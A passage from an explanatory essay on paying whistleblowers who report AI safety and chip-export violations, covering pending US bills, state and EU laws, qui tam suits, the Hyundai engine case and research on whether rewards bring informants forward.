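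One objection is that large awards would tempt people to stage violations. Grunewald answers that conspirators who staged one and paid a $10 million fine would get back only $1 million to $3 million. Using a shell company that never pays the fine would not help them, because the award is a share of what the government collects. An employee could profit by leading their employer into a violation, but Grunewald knows of no such case in other successful programs. The False Claims Act lets a judge cut the share of a relator who planned the fraud, but the Senate bill has no equivalent rule, so the Secretary would have to use their discretion to refuse payment.

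Employees might also exaggerate, or go to BIS without telling their employer. The bill discourages false reports through the perjury rule and lets the Secretary bar people who repeatedly submit reports that are not credible. It does less to encourage employees to speak to their employer first. The SEC considers internal reporting when it sets awards, as Grunewald points out, but the Senate's text limits the Secretary to considering the accuracy, relevance, timeliness and usefulness of the information. An employee who spends months trying to fix the problem internally could lose credit for timeliness.

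Grunewald takes the problem of violators abroad most seriously. Many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, where BIS needs the local government's help to collect a fine, and some could never pay a fine as large as the law allows. People who know about these companies would have little reason to risk reporting them. He answers that many of the companies involved are large and have business or assets in the United States. He mentions Supermicro, a Californian server maker accused of supplying a distributor in Russia.

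A later case partly supports him. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. This suggests that American law can reach some of the people involved. But a prosecution can end in a prison sentence with no large fine to share with a whistleblower, and the bill's award fund would receive only fines that the Commerce Secretary collects.

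The same fund would pay for running the program. Grunewald expected BIS's ordinary penalties, a median of $13 million a year since 1996, to be enough to start the program. Under the version the Senate passed, only fines from cases that depend on a whistleblower's information would go into the fund, so BIS would have to cover the first costs from its existing budget. That may make the 60-day deadline hard to meet at first. Once the program has paid all outstanding awards, BIS could spend what is left on export enforcement generally, and any remainder would go to the Treasury at the end of the year. IAPS warned that letting BIS spend the money this broadly would give it a reason to pursue unjust penalties, and recommended limiting the fund to awards and the program's core work.

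Grunewald also mentions qui tam suits as an alternative or addition to the award program. If Congress allowed them, an informant could sue a smuggler when BIS lacked the staff to act. He cautions that the constitutionality of such suits is disputed, and a suit over smuggling would be harder to defend than one over fraud, because smuggling chips usually costs the Treasury nothing.

### Why only one of the bills pays

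Congress can pay for tips about exports because export law already requires companies to get a license before they ship controlled chips and lets BIS impose fines, with a maximum that rises with the value of the shipment.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers many reports with no clear fine from which to pay an award. In LawAI's bioweapons example, the company may have broken no law, in which case there would be no fine to take a percentage of. Other employees would report violations, but the bill creates no new duties for AI companies, so the size of any fine would depend on which existing law the company broke. Congress could add an award for reports of violations, but it has not passed a general safety law for frontier developers, so most awards would have to come from laws written for other purposes, such as securities or export law.

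### California, New York and the EU

Some states do have safety laws for frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and catastrophic risk assessments. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) explains that the law's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of certain safety incidents. They can report violations of the law, or activities that pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public as a result of a catastrophic risk. Companies may not use contracts to stop these reports. They must also set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the employee who reported.

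An earlier version of the bill would have covered employees and contractors of frontier developers more generally, according to LawAI. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025) criticizes late amendments for narrowing who is eligible and weakening the safeguards. The change matters most when an engineer outside the safety team reports a danger that breaks no law, because there may be no statute to protect them. If they report a violation of SB 53, they can still rely on California's general whistleblower law.

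SB 53 carries fines of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are far below the $200 million fine in the chip example, and neither state gives the whistleblower a share. New York was nonetheless soliciting complaints from AI company employees, Clark (2026) reported in September in *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*. The state's general labor law protects employees who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

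California's Private Attorneys General Act works somewhat like qui tam. It lets employees sue on the state's behalf over Labor Code violations they have personally suffered, and the affected employees keep 35 percent of the penalties. SB 53's whistleblower sections are in the Labor Code, so the Act probably covers violations of them.

But the payments would be small. The standard penalty is $100 per affected employee for each pay period. A company that imposed an illegal confidentiality clause on 100 protected employees for a year of 26 pay periods would owe $260,000, of which the employees would share $91,000, or $910 each. Employees also could not use the Act to sue over a missing or false safety report, because the legislature put the reporting duties in a different code and left their enforcement to the attorney general. The Act might therefore pay employees whom a company has silenced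 or punished, but not for exposing a danger.

According to Cleary Gottlieb, employees in the European Union have been able to report suspected violations of the AI Act anonymously through an official online tool since November 2025, and protection against retaliation for these reports is due to begin on August 2, 2026.

### Where the two bills stood in December 2026

The chip bill has come closer to becoming law. The Office of Representative Tom Kean (2025) announced a House version in December 2025, with Democrat Julie Johnson as its other lead sponsor. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43 to 1 in April 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), a page that tracks the bill. The full House still has to pass the bill, and the two chambers must agree on one text.

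Supporters could have avoided a separate House vote by adding the measure to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. Lawmakers have used that bill for other export controls. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported on a move to include three export controls in it. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support on December 3 for a slate of chip restrictions in the defense package.

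The whistleblower program does not appear to be part of that deal. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, lists its three measures: the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to track exported chips; and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Negotiators had not released the final text as of December 4, so they could still add the program.

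The AI Whistleblower Protection Act has made much less progress. The U.S. Senate referred it to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee in May 2025, and neither chamber has passed it. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

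## Proposals to pay for disclosures about AI danger, and the evidence on rewards

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), Ethan Beri and Mauricio Baker propose an office that would take tips from across the AI industry, investigate them and pay informants a share of any penalty. They start from the SEC's range of 10 to 30 percent but would pay more unless the penalties are very large, because an employee of a leading developer may be giving up a lucrative career in an industry where people know each other.

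The office would accept anonymous tips, through a lawyer or an online platform, and would advise people unsure whether what they have seen breaks a rule. But it would need rules to enforce, and Beri and Baker suggest that it could help with domestic AI regulation, export controls on chips, and proposed international agreements on AI.

They know of only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI, Henry Wu's *AI Whistleblowers* (2025), which they describe as more theoretical. *Certified Safe* (2024) briefly recommends rewards as part of a plan for approval regulation, under which a developer would need a regulator's permission to go ahead with a frontier model. Such a system would create the legal duty that is now missing, so an employee could report a company for proceeding without permission.

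Some specialists in AI whistleblowing have not asked for rewards. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, advise legislators to protect whistleblowers' equity and visas, double their back pay and make retaliation a crime for the managers responsible. They also want companies to pay fines for retaliation, ideally to the employee they harmed, but they do not recommend an award for whistleblowing itself.

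### Fine-insured bounties

A 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent*, goes much further. In its example, Arkansas imposes a $1,000 fine on anyone who tries to advance AI and gives the money to whoever reported them. One member of a ten-person team could collect $9,000 by reporting the other nine, so each new colleague makes the project riskier for everyone on it. The essay adds that the fine could be far higher.

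The idea comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed enforcing criminal law this way, with insurers covering the fines. Someone with a history of buying AI chips would pay a higher premium, much as a driver who runs red lights pays more for car insurance. According to Extinction Bounties, a website that develops the proposal, few individuals or start-ups could cover a fine of tens of millions of dollars themselves. Insurance could therefore also help address Grunewald's concern about small chip smugglers.

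The scheme ensures that dangerous AI work is illegal by outlawing all progress in AI, which few legislatures would consider. The essay itself carries the label "Hare-brained scheme". Because the informant receives the whole fine, offenders can turn themselves in and collect their own fines, a flaw the essay partly acknowledges. Beri and Baker avoid this by keeping the reward below the penalty.

### What a qui tam law for AI safety would need

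Nobody appears to have published a detailed qui tam statute for AI safety, but the history of the False Claims Act suggests what one would need to include.

A qui tam law for AI would need a duty specific enough for a judge to tell whether a company had met it. For example, a company might have to run specified tests before releasing a model and give a regulator the true results, or keep the model's files under specified security. A general duty to release only safe models would leave the relator disputing an engineering judgment, as Roger Boisjoly did after the Challenger disaster.

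The penalty would have to be a fixed sum, because a company can break such a duty without causing a loss that could be tripled. If the law charged $1 million for each day a model was on the market without its required tests, the company would owe $90 million after 90 days. At the False Claims Act's rates, the relator would receive $13.5 million to $22.5 million if the Justice Department intervened and $22.5 million to $27 million if it did not. A daily penalty would give an employee a reason to wait while the sum grows, but a rule that only the first relator gets a share would make waiting risky.

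To give the law its best chance of surviving constitutional challenges, Congress would also have to assign the relator part of the government's claim for the penalty and let the Justice Department dismiss suits. A state could avoid those challenges under the federal Constitution by passing its own law and having its own courts hear the suits, since the limits apply to federal courts and the federal executive.

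### The Hyundai engineer

The United States already pays for reports of vehicle safety violations. In 2015 Congress created an award program for employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships. The informant's share and the $1 million threshold are the same as in the SEC's program. The program covers defects and reporting failures likely to cause an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury, even if nobody defrauded the government.

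Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 2016 with evidence that the company was mishandling engine defects. Hyundai fired him that year, accusing him of leaking trade secrets. In 2020 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia settled NHTSA's allegations that they had been too slow to recall about 1.6 million vehicles and had given the agency inaccurate information. In November 2021 NHTSA awarded Kim more than $24 million, its first whistleblower award.

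The settlement's announced penalties totaled $210 million, but the companies paid only $81 million to the government. They had to spend some of the rest on safety improvements and would owe the remainder only if they broke the agreement. Kim's award was 30 percent of the $81 million. Requiring a company to spend on safety may be better for the public, but it leaves less money to share with the whistleblower.

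NHTSA could penalize the companies without proving how many people the engines had hurt, because the law requires a carmaker to report a safety defect within days of identifying it and to recall the vehicles. A similar AI law could require a developer to report a dangerous test result or the theft of its model by a deadline, with a penalty in the tens of millions of dollars for hiding it. Employees would then have a violation to report before anyone was harmed.

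### Whether money brings people forward

Most well-known whistleblowers seem to have acted mainly on conscience. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and researched each using interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases run from 1978 to 2020. At least 87 percent of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, compared with 27 percent who appeared to have a financial one, and at least a third appeared to hold a grudge. Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, was the only one who might have acted solely for money.

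These figures are weak evidence of what rewards could do, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them. The sample also leaves out everyone who stayed silent or whose warning failed, the people a reward is supposed to help. The finding that 57 to 67 percent suffered retaliation has the same limitation, because famous cases may be unusually harsh.

Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, studied people who were eligible for a reward. They interviewed 26 of the 42 relators they identified in 17 settled False Claims Act cases against drug companies. All 26 said the reward had not motivated them to take part in the suit. The reasons they gave included integrity, public safety, justice, and fear of being blamed when the fraud came out.

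The law firm Gibson Dunn (2011), which defends companies in these cases, doubted this. It pointed to Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that received $155.6 million from drug-pricing settlements in December 2010. This example is weak evidence about employees, since Ven-a-Care was an outside business with no job to lose. But people have reason to describe their own motives generously, and everyone Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed had won money.

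The interviews also suggest that a reward can matter to people who were not looking for one. Only six of the 26 had set out to file a qui tam suit. The others filed one after seeing a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or after family or friends encouraged them. A lawyer who expects a share of the recovery can afford to take a case that the client could not pay for.

*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides better evidence of cause and effect. The study covers more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed between 1994 and 2012. Three appeals court decisions in that period increased relators' expected rewards, each only in its own region, so the researchers could compare courts there with those in the rest of the country before and after. Where expected rewards increased, the number of suits rose by 6.9 percent.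 The Justice Department also spent 36.5 percent longer investigating the average suit there, and slightly larger proportions ended in intervention or settlement. If money had mainly attracted baseless claims, those proportions should have fallen.

The study measures the effect of increasing an existing reward, so it cannot show what would happen if Congress introduced rewards in an industry that has never had them. The suits it examines also concern fraud, where the law is much clearer than it is for AI.

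Dey and colleagues also tracked up to 1,168 whistleblowers and found that speaking up cost them at most about $6,500 a year in income, against an expected reward of roughly $140,000. The income loss may be understated, because the researchers estimated each person's income from the neighborhood median, which would miss a large pay cut for someone who stayed in the same house. The reward would also be smaller relative to pay at an AI company. It was about three years' salary for an ordinary employee, but is only about three months' pay for an Anthropic engineer at the $557,000 median.

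Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a payment, though only with small sums and no career at risk. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017), financial rewards made participants significantly more likely to report lawbreaking. Beri and Baker cite a review by Niklas Wallmeier that reaches the same conclusion about experiments generally, but the review is part of a paper on another subject. The published version, *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier and Promann, 2025), tested the effects of protecting employees who report a manager for embezzlement and did not test rewards.

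### How large the penalty has to be

The value of a reward to an employee deciding whether to speak depends on the size of the penalty, the informant's share, and the chance that the case succeeds. Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in equity at risk when he left OpenAI. With a 30 percent share and a one-in-five chance of success, the penalty would have to be about $33 million for the expected reward to match that amount ($2 million ÷ (0.30 × 0.20)).

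The table applies the same share and odds to other penalties. California and New York do not give whistleblowers a share, so their rows show what a share would be worth if they did.

| Penalty | 30% award | Value at a one-in-five chance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum per violation) | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| $3 million (New York's maximum for a repeat violation) | $900,000 | $180,000 |
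| $33.3 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| $50 million (1% of $5 billion in revenue) | $15 million | $3 million |
| $200 million (the chip-smuggling example) | $60 million | $12 million |

Even if informants received a larger share of the fine, as Beri and Baker suggest, fines under the state laws would be too small to fund adequate rewards. An entire $1 million fine is only half of what Kokotajlo stood to lose, and a fine of exactly $1 million would not qualify for an award under the SEC's rules. Fines set as a proportion of revenue, which Ganz and Koch want for retaliation, would be large enough to share if they also applied to safety violations.

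The $33 million figure depends on the assumptions. An employee who sees only a 60 percent chance of losing the equity would need a penalty of $20 million. One who stands to lose only a year of Anthropic's median pay would need about $9 million. If the money arrives five years later and the employee discounts it at 5 percent a year, the penalty has to rise to about $43 million. Taxes and legal fees would raise it further.

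Securities whistleblowers have received awards of this size. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC's program had paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people by mid-2025. The average is about $5 million per person, though a few very large awards account for much of the total.

A reward does not have to cover every whistleblower's full loss. Most of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample came forward with no prospect of an award. But several of the drug-company relators said their colleagues had stayed silent because they would not risk their jobs, often for their families' sake. A larger reward might persuade people like those colleagues to come forward.

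### Conscience, weak tips and delay

Paying people to report wrongdoing could make reporting feel like a transaction and discourage those who would have done it anyway. The evidence on this is mixed. Butler and colleagues found that rewards did not substantially weaken participants' concern for how others would judge them. However, Wallmeier and Promann describe a field experiment by Fiorin in which education workers became less willing to report absent colleagues when they were paid to do so and the colleagues faced consequences. An AI engineer reporting a company's executives is in a different position, but an engineer whose report would have consequences for teammates may feel similar reluctance. A program could let informants decline the money, though that would not help if the offer alone makes other people suspect their motives.

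Rewards also attract many unproductive tips. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024 and paid 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips. Awards usually follow tips from earlier years, so the two numbers concern different cases, but they give an idea of how many tips the agency must sort through. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little to weaken compliance as long as they rarely lead to penalties. If they often did, companies would expect penalties whether or not they obeyed the law, and would have less reason to obey it.

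This answer depends on having enough competent staff. Critics of the SEC's program say that only 30 to 50 people handle its tips. An AI office would also need people who can tell a dangerous test result from an ordinary one, and it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them. Dropping rewards would not eliminate false reports. Wallmeier and Promann found that protecting whistleblowers without paying them increased both false and honest reports.

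Companies worry that employees will go straight to the government with problems a manager might have fixed in a week. Dey and colleagues found that the proportion of relators who had first complained internally did not drop after rewards rose, and 18 of the 22 company insiders interviewed by Kesselheim and colleagues had tried to resolve matters inside the company. Neither study includes employees who complained internally and never went to the authorities. Under the vehicle-safety program's rules, if a company has an internal reporting system that protects employees from retaliation, an informant must generally use it to qualify for an award. The rules make exceptions for people who reasonably expect retaliation or believe the company already knows. An AI program could copy these rules and add an exception for dangers too urgent to wait.

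A qui tam suit could make dangerous information public, which is a greater risk with AI than with most frauds. The relator's complaint has to describe the violation in detail and usually becomes public when the seal lifts, so it could reveal how to get past a model's safeguards and obtain help with a bioweapon. The relator could put the technical details in the evidence that goes only to the Justice Department and ask the judge to keep parts of the complaint sealed, but a complaint that is too vague may fail, as Boisjoly's claim about the boosters partly did. An award program mostly avoids this problem because the whistleblower's tip goes to an agency in confidence.

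Neither system pays quickly. The drug-company cases took an average of 4.9 years from filing to closure, and Kim waited about five years for his award. The relators' median share was $3 million after fees and taxes, yet most felt that it had not been worth the personal toll. One had sold two houses and lost his retirement savings and his cars. Only two of the 22 insiders still worked in the drug industry. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, can support people during the wait with grants and help finding lawyers who often work for free.

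The public also cannot wait five years if the danger is real. A qui tam suit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates, and the Department's usual remedy is money. NHTSA, by contrast, can order a recall without waiting to settle the penalty. An agency that received a tip about a dangerous AI model would need a similar power to halt the model's release or have it withdrawn.
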